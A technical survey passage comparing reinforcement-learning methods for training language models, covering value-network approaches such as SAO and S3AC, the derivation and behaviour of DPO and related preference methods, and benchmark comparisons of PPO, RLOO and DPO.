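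Hou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Single-Rollout Asynchronous Optimization for Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, published in July, built a method called SAO around this idea. It samples one attempt per prompt and changes how training handles tokens from older policies. Let $\rho_t$ be a token's current probability divided by its probability when the older policy wrote it. SAO multiplies the token's advantage by

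$$f(\rho_t)=\begin{cases}\rho_t & \text{if } 1-\epsilon_{\text{low}}<\rho_t<1+\epsilon_{\text{high}}\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

In the mathematics runs, this kept tokens with ratios between 0.7 and 6. If a token has a positive advantage but its probability has fallen to a tenth of its earlier value, PPO still trains on it, whereas SAO drops it.

Hou and colleagues pretrain the value network extensively and train it on observed rewards. They update it twice for each policy update so that it can keep up with changes in the policy. They also freeze its attention layers because they found that these layers caused most of its unstable gradients.

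SAO also skips text that the policy did not write, such as error messages and test results, and connects the last token of one action directly to the first token of the next. If a test result lowers the predicted reward from 0.6 to 0.1, the drop counts against the end of the action that triggered the test. The value network does not have to make predictions in the middle of the test output.

The comparison of SAO with GRPO used a 30-billion-parameter model and 128 answers per update. For GRPO, these were eight answers to each of 16 prompts. On mathematics problems, the model could run Python code as it worked. The table shows accuracy in percent, which for SWE-bench Verified is the share of real software bugs the model fixed.

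| Benchmark | Before training | GRPO | GRPO with SAO's clipping | SAO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 | 80.4 | 84.2 | 93.5 | 97.3 |
| BeyondAIME | 53.3 | 54.8 | 70.8 | 74.8 |
| HMMT, November 2025 | 75.2 | 76.0 | 84.0 | 88.3 |
| IMO-AnswerBench | 53.3 | 55.8 | 70.0 | 74.0 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 23.0 | – | 27.0 | 29.8 |

Most of SAO's lead over ordinary GRPO comes from the clipping. On BeyondAIME, the new clipping raised GRPO's score by 16 points, and switching to SAO added four more. Ordinary GRPO's scores come from before it collapsed, after about 160 steps. GRPO with the new clipping is the fairer comparison for judging the value network. SAO's advantage over it appeared only after about 400 steps, so a shorter experiment might have shown a tie.

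The ablations show how much depends on training the value network well.

| Version | AIME 2025 | BeyondAIME |
|---|---|---|
| SAO | 97.3 | 74.8 |
| One value update per policy update | 95.0 | 69.8 |
| Attention layers not frozen | 90.6 | 74.5 |
| VAPO, without SAO's clipping | 91.3 | 69.0 |
| Average of each prompt's last eight rewards, no value network | 79.8 | 55.3 |

The last version scored about the same as the model before training, so sampling one answer per prompt was not enough by itself, at least with a baseline that averages past rewards. That average can be badly out of date if the policy has improved since the prompt was last sampled. FlashREINFORCE avoids this problem by using the current batch's mean reward.

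Hou and colleagues also tested whether the value network should make predictions for each token or for each turn. After 400 steps, the token-level version scored 66.8% on BeyondAIME, compared with 62.8% for the better of two turn-level versions. SAPO, described earlier, instead matched PPO while computing one advantage per turn. Its household and shopping tasks have much shorter turns than mathematical reasoning, so less can change within a turn.

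A further experiment switched the reward during training from favoring a cute writing style to a melodramatic one and then a classical one. Rewards recovered faster after each switch with SAO's value network than with a baseline that averaged the last 128 rewards. Just after a switch, that average still includes rewards from the old goal, which makes it a misleading baseline.

Z.ai used SAO in the agent training of GLM-5.2, an open model with 750 billion parameters, about 40 billion of them active per token. This shows that a value network is practical at that scale, but the evidence that SAO is better than GRPO comes from the 30-billion-parameter model.

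### Does the advantage depend on the type of task?

The best test of this is *Li2SAO* (Bai, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which reproduced part of SAO on a smaller model with 4 billion parameters. It left out the value pretraining because Hou and colleagues' pretrained value network was not publicly available. The paper used the same asynchronous system to train the model on two kinds of mathematics task, one where it wrote a single answer and one where it could repeatedly call a Python interpreter. It then tested the model on three years of AIME problems, with 16 attempts per problem.

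After 500 steps, GRPO scored 63.6% on single answers, and the method with a value network scored 61.9%. With the interpreter, the method with a value network scored 63.2%, and GRPO scored 61.8%. The differences are small, but they fit the idea that a value network is more useful when an episode includes several distinct decisions.

The lack of pretraining hurt performance at first. After 100 steps, the method with a value network trailed GRPO by 9.9 points on single answers and 6.0 points with the interpreter. When policy training began, the value network's explained variance was about −3 on single answers and −5 with the interpreter, far worse than predicting a constant.

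Bai and colleagues fixed this by starting with GRPO. Their full method samples eight answers per prompt and trains the policy with group advantages while the value network learns which answers in a group succeeded. Once the network's predictions are good enough, training switches permanently to one answer per prompt. This raised the final scores to 67.0% on single answers and 64.6% with the interpreter, better than either method alone. EVPO, by contrast, can switch back and forth throughout training.

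GRPO's lead on single answers disappeared once the value network was better initialized. The type of task may matter less than it appeared to in the first comparison, although better initialization helps more on some tasks than on others.

### S3AC: value networks for very large models

*S3AC* (Shen, Cheng and colleagues, October 2026) tested value networks on much larger models. It found that pretraining a value network only on the starting policy's answers gives it very few long, correct examples. Among answers longer than 24,000 tokens, 5.0% were correct at the start of training and 61.8% after 1,600 updates. A network trained only on the early answers could learn that long answers nearly always fail, which stops being true as the policy improves.

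S3AC pretrains the value network on answers from policies of different strengths. With a 35-billion-parameter model, this gave a final average of 80.8%, compared with 79.9% when pretraining used only the starting policy's answers. The mixed set also had five times as many answers, so the gain may come partly from the amount of data.

The new output layer had only 2,048 parameters but accounted for over 99% of the squared gradient during the first ten updates. With a strict gradient-clipping limit, this layer would also shrink the much smaller gradients in the rest of the network. S3AC starts the output layer with smaller weights and raises the clipping limit from 1 to 10. The higher limit made little difference to the final prediction error in pretraining, so it may be less important than the choice of data.

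For some models, S3AC also uses the value network to choose prompts before generating any answers. It combines the network's prediction with the prompt's past results to estimate the success rate $\hat p$, and then accepts the prompt with probability

$$a=a_{\min}+(1-a_{\min})\,4\hat p(1-\hat p)$$

With $a_{\min}=0.3$, it always accepts prompts with an estimated success rate of 50% and accepts those with an estimated success rate of 90% about 55% of the time. The policy therefore generates fewer answers to prompts that are too easy or too hard to teach it much.

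The table compares S3AC with the best critic-free method in each setting. GRPO-X is an improved version of GRPO, and REINFORCE++ uses the average and standard deviation of the whole batch. Scores are average accuracy in percent, and they are comparable only within a row because each row uses a different set of benchmarks.

| Model | Answers per prompt | Best critic-free method | S3AC | S3AC selects prompts? |
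|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intern-S2, 397 billion | 8 | 85.1 (GRPO-X) | 87.3 | No |
| Intern-S2-Preview, 35 billion | 8 | 76.4 (GRPO-X) | 80.5 | Yes |
| Intern-S2-Preview, 35 billion | 1 | 70.4 (REINFORCE++) | 80.9 | Yes |
| Qwen2.5-Math, 1.5 billion | 16 | 42.7 (GRPO-X) | 43.3 | Yes |
| Qwen2.5-Math, 1.5 billion | 1 | 40.4 (REINFORCE++) | 43.0 | Yes |
| R1-Distill, 1.5 billion | 16 | 29.5 (GRPO-X) | 31.4 | Yes |
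| R1-Distill, 1.5 billion | 1 | 30.4 (FlashREINFORCE) | 29.8 | Yes |

The 397-billion-parameter comparison best isolates the value network's effect because S3AC and GRPO-X both sampled prompts uniformly. S3AC scored higher on all five benchmarks, but the value network was not the only difference, since GRPO-X also had a mechanism to control the randomness of the policy's choices that S3AC lacked.

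At 35 billion parameters, S3AC without prompt selection scored 79.0% with eight answers per prompt. Prompt selection accounts for about 1.5 points of full S3AC's 4.1-point lead over GRPO-X, and the value network and any other differences account for the remaining 2.6.

The result with one answer per prompt also depends on batch size. S3AC reached 80.9% when it collected 8,192 answers at a time, but with 4,096 it scored 76.9% with prompt selection and 74.4% without. GRPO-X scored 76.4% using groups and the same number of training answers, so the value network did not clearly beat group sampling here. Both critic-free methods with one answer per prompt improved at first and then got worse. The value network prevented this decline, and S3AC kept most of its gains through 1,600 updates.

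Shen and colleagues did not systematically test how results vary between training runs, so the small differences for the 1.5-billion-parameter models are weak evidence. The consistent gains across benchmarks for the larger models are more convincing. S3AC took 27% to 40% more time per policy update than GRPO-X, partly because it trained the value network twice on each batch. The researchers gave both methods the same number of updates, so GRPO-X could have made more updates in the time S3AC took. They also did not test agent tasks with many turns.

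### What explains the conflicting results?

Two comparisons from 2025 seem to conflict. De Oliveira and colleagues found that PPO beat every critic-free method on classic control tasks, except on CartPole. On mathematics, DeepSeek-AI found that GRPO did considerably better than PPO at PPO's usual settings, as reported in the supplement to *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (2025).

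Wei and colleagues' analysis, in which small batches and long episodes both favor PPO, helps explain the control results. The critic-free methods used only eight episodes per update, and episodes on tasks such as HalfCheetah are long.

The results also depended on settings. GRPO failed on HalfCheetah without discounting but learned best there with a discount factor of 0.9. PPO's weak result on CartPole may also reflect its settings. It often reached the maximum score and then deteriorated, and the researchers did not tune the number of training passes to prevent this. The CartPole result is therefore poor evidence that short tasks favor critic-free methods.

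In the DeepSeek-AI experiment, most of the gap between PPO and GRPO came from tuning. The team trained a 16-billion-parameter model on a standard set of mathematics problems. PPO did much worse than GRPO at λ = 0.95 but came close to it at λ = 1. As shown earlier, at λ = 0.95 the final reward reaches only the last part of an answer, so that setting was unsuitable for PPO. The methods, as the team describes them, also differ in that PPO subtracts the reference-model penalty from the reward at every token, which may discourage long answers. The value network may therefore not be the cause of the small remaining gap.

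DeepSeek-AI favored GRPO mainly for practical reasons. If PPO needs careful tuning and a second large network just to match GRPO, the simpler method is better. The team also argued that predicting rewards becomes harder when a model revises its reasoning, since an early mistake may not affect the final answer. This is a difficulty for value networks, but SAO and S3AC both improved results on long reasoning after changing how the value network was trained.

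The table lists the main comparisons by batch size. For the control tasks, it gives the batch size used by the critic-free methods.

| Comparison | Answers or episodes per update | Result with a value network |
|---|---|---|
| Control tasks, de Oliveira and colleagues | 8 | Better on four of five tasks |
| SAO | 128 | Better on all five benchmarks |
| S3AC, 35 billion, groups of eight | 512 | Better on all seven benchmarks |
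| S3AC, 397 billion | 1,024 | Better on all five benchmarks |
| Mathematics, Wei and colleagues | 1,024 | Tied, or worse with heavy bootstrapping |
| Terminal tasks, Wei and colleagues | 2,048 | Tied |

S3AC beat GRPO-X at 1,024 answers per update, but Wei and colleagues found no advantage for PPO in mathematics at the same batch size, so batch size alone cannot explain the difference. Answer length is one possible reason. The mathematics runs allowed 4,096 tokens per answer, while the S3AC runs allowed about 62,000, and longer answers should move the crossover to larger batches. Model size and value network training also differed, so these results do not establish that answer length was the cause.

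A direct test would train SAO or S3AC at several batch sizes while keeping the prompts, clipping and model fixed. If the analysis by Wei and colleagues applies to large models, the lead over GRPO should shrink as batches grow. If the lead persists, the value network must be helping in some way that larger batches cannot replace. Perhaps it steers the policy toward different answers over many updates, an effect the analysis does not cover because it describes one update at a time.

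### What open models use

GRPO and related methods remain the usual choice for open models. *AgentOmnia* (July 2026), a report on a model for agent tasks, describes using GRPO with changes to keep training stable and a curriculum for difficult tasks. Shen and colleagues list DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, Kimi K2.5, Kimi K3, MiMo-V2.6 and Intern-S2-Preview as trained with critic-free methods.

Value networks never disappeared completely. *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a survey of attempts to reproduce DeepSeek-R1, lists mostly GRPO projects but also some that used PPO, such as Qwen2.5-7B-SimpleRL-Zero. For Open-Reasoner-Zero, Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used ordinary PPO with λ = 1 and no reference-model penalty. Answer length and benchmark scores both rose during training, much as they had for DeepSeek-R1-Zero. By mid-2026, GLM-5.2, one of the largest open models, had also been trained with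 a value network, using SAO.

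## How does one network learn directly from preferences?

Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) trains the policy on a fixed set of answer pairs, in each of which a person or another model has marked the better answer. Its loss looks like an ordinary classification loss but is derived from the same KL-penalized objective as RLHF with PPO.

### From a reward to a classification loss

If the policy could assign any probabilities at all to the answers to a prompt $x$, the best one for this objective would be

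$$\pi_r(y\mid x)=\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\frac{e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)},\qquad Z(x)=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}}\big[e^{r(x,y)/\beta}\big]$$

The exponential favors answers with high rewards, and $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. With β = 0.1, a reward advantage of 0.1 over another answer multiplies the odds between them by about 2.7, and an advantage of 0.5 multiplies them by about 148. This policy is optimal because the objective for any policy π equals

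$$\beta\log Z(x)-\beta\,\mathbb{D}_{\text{KL}}[\pi\,\|\,\pi_r]$$

The first term doesn't depend on π, and the divergence is zero only when π equals $\pi_r$.

Researchers knew this solution before DPO, but computing $Z(x)$ would mean adding up every possible answer. Rafailov and colleagues got around this by solving the equation for the reward:

$$r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi_r(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}+\beta\log Z(x)$$

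The Bradley-Terry model depends only on the difference between two answers' rewards. Both answers respond to the same prompt, so $\beta\log Z(x)$ cancels. Replacing $\pi_r$ with the policy in training gives the DPO loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}=-\mathbb{E}\big[\log\sigma(\hat r_w-\hat r_l)\big],\qquad \hat r=\beta\log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{ref}})$$

Here $\hat r_w$ and $\hat r_l$ are the implicit rewards of the preferred and rejected answers. Each is β times the log of the ratio between the answer's probability under the policy and its probability under the reference model. The loss is the same as for training a reward model, except that the implicit reward replaces the reward model's score. Fitting the implicit rewards to the labels also trains the policy, so there is no separate reinforcement learning stage.

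The gradient shows what each pair does to the policy:

$$\nabla_\theta\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}=-\beta\,\mathbb{E}\big[\sigma(\hat r_l-\hat r_w)\,\big(\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)-\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)\big)\big]$$

An update makes the preferred answer more likely relative to the rejected one. The weight $\sigma(\hat r_l-\hat r_w)$ is close to 1 when the implicit rewards rank the pair wrongly by a wide margin, and close to 0 when they rank it correctly by a wide margin. Rafailov and colleagues found that the model could degenerate without this weight.

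### When the preferred answer becomes less likely

Suppose β is 0.1 and training has produced a log-ratio of +2 for the preferred answer and −3 for the rejected one. The implicit rewards are 0.2 and −0.3, so the margin is 0.5 and the loss is $-\log\sigma(0.5)=0.474$. Log-ratios of −2 and −7 give the same margin and loss.

| | Preferred answer's probability, relative to the reference | Rejected answer's probability, relative to the reference | Margin | Loss |
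|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start of training | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.693 |
| Log-ratios +2 and −3 | 7.4 | 0.05 | 0.5 | 0.474 |
| Log-ratios −2 and −7 | 0.14 | 0.0009 | 0.5 | 0.474 |

In the last row, the policy has become much less likely to write the answer that people preferred. The lost probability must have gone to other answers, and this pair contains no information about whether those answers are good.

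Falling probabilities are common in practice. *Direct Value Optimization* (2025) describes DPO runs in which the margin kept growing while the implicit reward of the preferred answers gradually fell. *From r to Q* (Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues, 2024) explains why some decline is expected. Averaged over answers from the reference model, the log-ratio equals minus a KL divergence, so it is negative whenever the two models differ. If the reference model writes answers A and B equally often and the policy writes A 80% of the time, the log-ratios are +0.47 and −0.92, which average −0.22.

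Developers often create the reference model by fine-tuning on the preferred answers. Those answers then resemble samples from the reference model, so their average log-ratio should fall too. In an experiment with a 2.8-billion-parameter model, the implicit rewards of both preferred and rejected answers fell when training began with fine-tuning, but showed little trend without it. A decline therefore doesn't by itself indicate failure, though the probability may not move to better answers.

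### What takes the place of the value network?

DPO doesn't need a value network because the policy writes no answers during training, so there are no advantages to estimate. Instead, the rejected answer partly serves as a baseline. Given two answers with rewards of 1 and 0, RLOO assigns them advantages of +1 and −1. At the start of training, DPO's update for the same two answers points in the same direction. But RLOO samples its answers from the current policy, while DPO uses a dataset of answers that another model may have written.

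Rafailov and colleagues argue that DPO also avoids a source of instability in PPO. The term $\beta\log Z(x)$ acts as a value for the prompt and is high when the reference model often writes high-reward answers. PPO uses a learned baseline to account for this term, but in DPO it cancels exactly. However, a group average also removes most of the difference between prompts. The cancellation also doesn't replace the predictions a value network makes partway through an answer.

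The main source of noise in DPO is the finite set of labeled pairs. A developer using PPO can reduce noise by sampling more answers. Repeated passes over DPO's dataset average out the randomness of small batches, but not errors in the labels. Suppose 73% of labelers would prefer one answer to another. The loss is then lowest at a margin of $\log(0.73/0.27)$, or about 1, which corresponds to a gap of 10 between the log-ratios when β is 0.1. If only one labeler judges the pair, the preference appears unanimous in the dataset, and the loss for that pair always falls as the margin grows. Conflicting labels on similar pairs or stopping training early can limit the margin.

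*Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution*, a 2026 paper, bounds the average squared error in the estimated reward differences. For a fixed number of prompts and possible answers, doubling the number of labeled pairs roughly halves the bound. The possible error is largest for comparisons that rarely appear in the data.

Other errors remain even with unlimited pairs. *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) distinguishes errors caused by limited data, by a limited network, and by representing preferences as differences between scores. If people prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, for example, no set of scores can reproduce all three preferences. A Bradley-Terry reward model has the same limitation.

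DPO has a further problem when the network can't represent the optimal policy for the true reward. Gopalan, Ray Chowdhury and Banerjee show in *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (2025) that training can then reverse some preferences or even lower the policy's true reward. The result also depends heavily on which pairs the dataset contains. Their method, AuxDPO, adds auxiliary variables to the loss to bring the result closer to RLHF's.

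### The policy as an implicit value function

The derivation of DPO treats a whole answer as one action. Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues derived the same loss token by token. An answer's log-ratio is the sum of its tokens' log-ratios, and for the optimal policy $\pi^*$ each of these satisfies

$$r(s_t,a_t)+V^*(s_{t+1})-V^*(s_t)=\beta\,\big[\log\pi^*(a_t\mid s_t)-\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(a_t\mid s_t)\big]$$

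The left side has the same form as the one-step error in generalized advantage estimation, with no discount. Here the error comes from the probabilities of the policy and the reference model instead of a value network, so one can read the policy as an implicit value function. Summing the errors over an answer cancels the intermediate values and leaves the total reward minus the value of the prompt. That value is the same for both answers in a pair, so it drops out of the loss, as $\beta\log Z(x)$ did.

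However, $V^*$ differs from what an ordinary value network predicts. It describes the optimal policy instead of the current one, and it subtracts the KL penalties still to come. For a single reward $R$ at the end of the answer, it equals

$$V^*(s)=\beta\log\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\big[e^{R/\beta}\mid s\big]$$

Suppose writing "17.05 − 14.40" in the train question lowers the reference model's chance of success from 0.6 to 0.1. An ordinary value network's estimate for that model would fall by 0.5. With β = 0.1, $V^*$ falls only from 0.95 to 0.77, because the optimal policy could still reach a correct answer with a modest KL penalty. The corresponding log-ratio is −1.8, so the optimal policy is one-sixth as likely as the reference model to write that line.

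This interpretation assumes that labelers' choices follow the Bradley-Terry model, that both answers start from the same prompt and run to the end, that each token fully determines the next state, and that training has reached the optimal policy. *On KL-Regularized Policy Optimization* (Zhang, 2026) proves a matching result for a related method that trains on rewards. That result holds if the data covers every possible answer and the model fits the target exactly, which no real training run achieves.

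Tools with unpredictable results break the assumption about the next state. Suppose an agent's only action is to run a search that works half the time. The action has probability 1 under both models, so its log-ratio is always 0. But the formula for whole answers would make successful searches more likely than failed ones, which the policy cannot do. Zhang gives a similar one-action counterexample.

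### Does it give credit to the right tokens?

Even for ordinary text, the DPO loss depends only on each answer's total log-ratio. A total of +2 could come from one decisive token or from 0.02 on each of 100 tokens. In theory, enough data would determine the correct split among tokens, because the probabilities of all possible next tokens must add up to 1. But with limited preference pairs, many splits can fit about equally well.

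Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues gave the first evidence of token-level credit with an example. They took a correct summary of a Reddit post about a job offer and changed the salary from $38,000 to $250,000 and the job from entry-level to management. The implicit rewards from a DPO-trained model differed at the changed words and stayed about the same elsewhere. They describe this as a qualitative result that needs testing at larger scale.

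Gao, Chen and colleagues (2026) provide a better test in *Unleashing Implicit Rewards*. They used DPO to train reward models on correct and incorrect answers from four language models, and trained others with their own method, IPVRM. IPVRM also uses log-ratios but trains them to predict the final result from every partial answer, which is close to a value network's usual task. The table shows percentage accuracy at choosing the best of several complete answers, and an F1 score out of 100 for finding mistaken steps in mathematical reasoning.

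| Model | Choosing answers, DPO | Choosing answers, IPVRM | Finding mistakes, DPO | Finding mistakes, IPVRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, 0.6 billion | 26.3 | 28.1 | 27.8 | 39.1 |
| Qwen3, 8 billion | 46.7 | 46.8 | 42.4 | 45.6 |
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion | 7.7 | 8.6 | 27.5 | 34.0 |
| Llama 3.2, 3 billion | 19.9 | 20.7 | 31.9 | 38.3 |

DPO was nearly as good at judging complete answers but 3 to 11 points worse at finding mistakes. Log-ratios can therefore contain information about individual steps, but comparing whole answers is a poor way to train them to do so. The solutions in the second test also had a different format from the training data, which may have hurt DPO's performance more.

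Gao and colleagues then added each kind of credit to GRPO training. Credit from DPO raised average accuracy on mathematics for two of the four models and lowered it for the other two. Credit from IPVRM raised it for all four, though by only 0.1 points for one of them.

Credit may be more reliable when it is assigned to steps rather than tokens. *Agentic Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Step Rewards* (2025) reports that implicit rewards learned with a DPO-style loss worked better for agents when each step got one reward than when each token did. Token-level credit can still improve DPO itself. *Se-DPO* (2026) reports gains from giving more weight to tokens with large log-ratios, and larger gains from updating the weights as those tokens changed during training.

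### Contrastive Preference Learning for robots

The same approach works in control tasks, where people compare short segments of behavior. *Contrastive Preference Learning* (Hejna, Rafailov and colleagues, 2023) assumes that people judge a segment by its regret, meaning how far its actions fall short of the best ones available, rather than by the reward it earns. Suppose a robot earns a reward only on reaching a goal, and neither of two segments gets that far. Both earn zero, but a person would probably prefer the one that moves toward the goal.

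Regret is the negative of the optimal advantages added up over the segment. If the goal also includes a bonus for keeping several actions likely, the optimal advantage of an action equals $\alpha\log\pi^*(a\mid s)$, where α sets the size of the bonus. The policy's log-probabilities can thus replace the advantages, which gives the CPL loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{CPL}}=-\mathbb{E}\left[\log\sigma\left(\alpha\sum_{\text{preferred}}\gamma^t\log\pi_\theta(a_t\mid s_t)-\alpha\sum_{\text{rejected}}\gamma^t\log\pi_\theta(a_t\mid s_t)\right)\right]$$

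The segments can start in different states because an advantage already subtracts the value of the state. Hejna and colleagues show that DPO is a special case in which each segment is one action long and both start in the same state.

CPL recovers the optimal policy given unlimited preferences, but with a finite dataset, many policies can reach the same loss, including some that favor actions absent from the data. The earlier example with log-ratios of −2 and −7 showed this problem. To counter it, Hejna and colleagues multiply the rejected segment's sum by a number λ between 0 and 1. With λ = 0.5, lowering both sums by 5 reduces the margin by 2.5α instead of leaving it unchanged, so the loss rises.

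*Contrastive Preference Learning* compares CPL with P-IQL, an actor-critic method that learns a reward function, two value functions and a policy. Both methods trained a policy to control a simulated robot arm from images, for 200,000 steps on one GPU.

| Method | Parameters | Training time |
|---|---|---|
| P-IQL | 9.6 million | 16.5 hours |
| CPL | 2.1 million | 10.2 hours |

CPL used 78% fewer parameters and 38% less time. When the dataset included comparisons between every pair of segments, CPL did better on four of the six image-based tasks and tied on another. With only one comparison per segment, the two methods performed about equally on most tasks.

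A program generated the labels in these tests using the regret model, which CPL assumes, although P-IQL also received labels based on advantages. Results with human labels were more mixed. CPL beat P-IQL on three of four datasets of simulated walking and hopping, but scored 48.3 against 71.6 on the fourth. Those datasets had 100 or 500 human preferences, so Hejna and colleagues first trained a separate model to predict preferences and used it to label more pairs. CPL still needed no value function, but they had to train another network besides the policy.

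### VIMPO: an implicit value function for training on rewards

Kang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *VIMPO*, published in June, bring the implicit value function back into reinforcement learning. As in GRPO, a program scores a group of answers to each prompt. VIMPO uses ordinary expected reward instead of $V^*$, which adds a KL term to the equation for each token. Adding up the equations over an answer gives a target for its total log-ratio:

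$$\mathcal{L}_V=\frac12\left[\sum_t\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(a_t\mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a_t\mid s_t)}-\beta\,\text{KL}_t\right)-(R-\bar R)\right]^2$$

Here $\text{KL}_t$ is the divergence between the two models' next-token probabilities, and $\bar R$ is the group's average reward. Training treats $\text{KL}_t$ as a constant. The average reward serves as the value of the prompt, and the value at the end of the answer is zero because no reward remains.

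The gradient of this loss multiplies every token's log-probability gradient by the same number, so tokens don't get individual credit. At the start of training, when all the log-ratios are zero, that number is proportional to $R-\bar R$, so the update points in the same direction as one with a plain group baseline.

Token-level credit comes from a second loss, PPO's clipped objective with the advantage

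$$\hat A_t=\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(a_t\mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a_t\mid s_t)}-\beta\,\text{KL}_t$$

The advantage is computed without the reward and is positive when a token's log-ratio is above the policy's average in that state. If the first loss has made a useful token more likely, the second loss makes it more likely still, but it would also amplify an accidental change. In an ablation, training worked without the second loss, but adding it sped up learning and moved the policy much further from the reference model.

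Kang and colleagues tested VIMPO with a 4-billion-parameter model and eight answers per prompt. Average accuracy on four mathematics benchmarks rose from 21.1% before training to 39.5%, compared with 37.4% for GRPO. In another test, they reversed a quarter of the rewards at random, and after 200 updates VIMPO scored 35.9% and GRPO 32.2%.

These results are promising but provide little evidence on whether the implicit value function identifies the decisive steps. Each method had only one training run, and Kang and colleagues tuned VIMPO's two coefficients but not the learning rate for either method. The second loss might help only because it makes updates larger, which a GRPO run with a higher learning rate could test. They also did not compare VIMPO with PPO or VAPO. VIMPO avoids training a value network, but it needs a reference model, which their GRPO runs did not use.

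Zhang proposes a related method, KLPO, that computes log-ratios relative to the policy that generated the answer. It doesn't need a separate reference model or a group of answers, and its expected gradient remains correct when tools return random results.

### Removing the reference model or sampling new pairs

Some variants of DPO change which networks training requires. *SimPO* (2024) removes the reference model by replacing the log-ratio with the answer's average log-probability per token. The loss is

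$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SimPO}}=-\mathbb{E}\big[\log\sigma\big(\beta\,(u_w-u_l)-\gamma\big)\big]$$

where $u_w$ and $u_l$ are these averages for the preferred and rejected answers, and γ is now a target margin instead of a discount factor. Averaging keeps an answer's score from depending directly on how many tokens it has.

Without the reference model, the loss no longer corresponds to the KL-penalized goal, because nothing in it measures how far the policy has moved. As with DPO, the loss stays the same if the scores of both answers fall by the same amount. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* warns that SimPO can be less stable than DPO when training is aggressive. Saving memory is also not a strong reason to switch from DPO to SimPO, since DPO doesn't have to keep the reference model loaded during training.

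Online DPO keeps the DPO loss but replaces the fixed dataset with comparisons collected during training. At each update, the policy writes two answers to a prompt, and a judge, which can be a person, a reward model or another language model, chooses the better one. Guo and colleagues proposed a version in 2024 that uses a language model as the judge. If training makes bad answers outside the original dataset more likely, the policy will start to write them, and the judge can then choose better answers over them.

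Sampling new pairs brings back slow generation and sampling noise, and it requires a judge throughout training. It still doesn't require a value network, because each answer is compared only with the other answer in its pair. Comparing online DPO with PPO therefore isolates the effect of the value network better than comparing ordinary DPO with PPO, although the losses still differ.

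## Does direct preference training match reinforcement learning?

DPO on a fixed set of preference pairs usually does somewhat worse than well-tuned reinforcement learning, but the missing value network is probably not the main reason. When DPO trains on new answers from the current policy, much of the gap usually closes, even though DPO still has no value network.

As noted earlier, a plain comparison of PPO with DPO changes three things at once.

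| Method | New answers during training | Separate reward model | Value network |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| RLOO or GRPO | Yes | Yes | No |
| Online DPO with a reward model as judge | Yes | Yes | No |
| DPO | No | No | No |

Comparing PPO with RLOO comes closest to testing the effect of the value network, while comparing online DPO with DPO tests the combined effect of new answers and a reward model.

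### Removing the value network

Ahmadian and colleagues trained models of about 7 billion parameters to summarize Reddit posts and to hold helpful, harmless conversations. For each dataset and starting model, all the reinforcement learning methods used the same reward model. GPT-4 compared each method's answers with answers from the dataset. The table shows the percentage of comparisons in which GPT-4 preferred the trained model's answer.

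| Method | Learned baseline | Summaries, Pythia | Dialogue, Pythia | Dialogue, Llama |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | Yes | 67.6 | 29.2 | 32.0 |
| Policy gradient with λ = 1 | Yes | 70.4 | 36.4 | 52.3 |
| REINFORCE with a running average | No | 70.7 | 37.9 | 55.3 |
| RLOO, 2 answers per prompt | No | 74.2 | 47.6 | 62.2 |
| RLOO, 4 answers per prompt | No | 77.9 | 43.7 | 64.1 |
| DPO | No | 66.6 | 39.0 | 61.9 |

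RLOO with four answers beat PPO by 32.1 points in the last column, but little of that came from dropping the value network. Setting λ to 1 and removing PPO's clipping, while keeping the learned baseline, added 20.3 points. Replacing the learned baseline with a running average added 3.0, and sampling four answers per prompt added the remaining 8.8. Even the 3.0 points may not be due to the baseline alone, since REINFORCE also gave every token credit for the whole answer, including KL penalties on earlier tokens.

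The PPO run also seems to have failed. Its Llama dialogue answers averaged 16.5 tokens, compared with 60.6 for RLOO and 104.4 for DPO. Yuan and colleagues later traced a similar collapse in answer length to a badly initialized value network, and that may have happened here too. A better PPO run would probably narrow the gap.

How DPO compares with reinforcement learning in this experiment depends on the reinforcement learning method. DPO beat PPO in both dialogue tests, by 30 points with Llama, but lost to RLOO in all three tests.

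### PPO against DPO in 2024

Two larger comparisons from 2024 favored PPO. In *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?*, Xu, Fu and colleagues tested dialogue with 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 models and programming with Code Llama models of up to 34 billion parameters. They also tried iterative DPO, which repeatedly samples answers from the model, labels them and trains on the new pairs.

| Test | Before | DPO | Iterative DPO | PPO |
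|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dialogue, score from a separate reward model | 0.532 | 0.611 | 0.678 | 0.718 |
| Safety dataset, share of safe answers | 52.1% | 95.8% | 99.9% | 99.5% |
| Safety dataset, helpfulness score | −2.12 | −2.86 | −2.96 | +1.69 |
| APPS programming, introductory problems | 38.6% | – | 34.2% | 44.4% |
| CodeContests programming | 15.2% | 0.0% | 3.2% | 22.4% |

The programming results used the 34-billion-parameter model. On APPS, iterative DPO and PPO both got their feedback from test cases, so a better learned reward model cannot explain PPO's lead. Iterative DPO also trained mostly on the model's own programs, with correct solutions from the dataset used when every attempt failed. The remaining possible explanations are the loss, the value network, how often training collected new answers, and tuning.

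Tuning greatly affected PPO's results. With a batch size of 64 and without normalizing advantages, PPO lowered the APPS score from 38.6% to 18.0%. Normalizing advantages brought it back to 38.1%, larger batches raised it to 42.3%, and letting the reference model slowly follow the policy raised it to 44.4%. With the 7-billion-parameter model, even tuned PPO did no better than the starting model.

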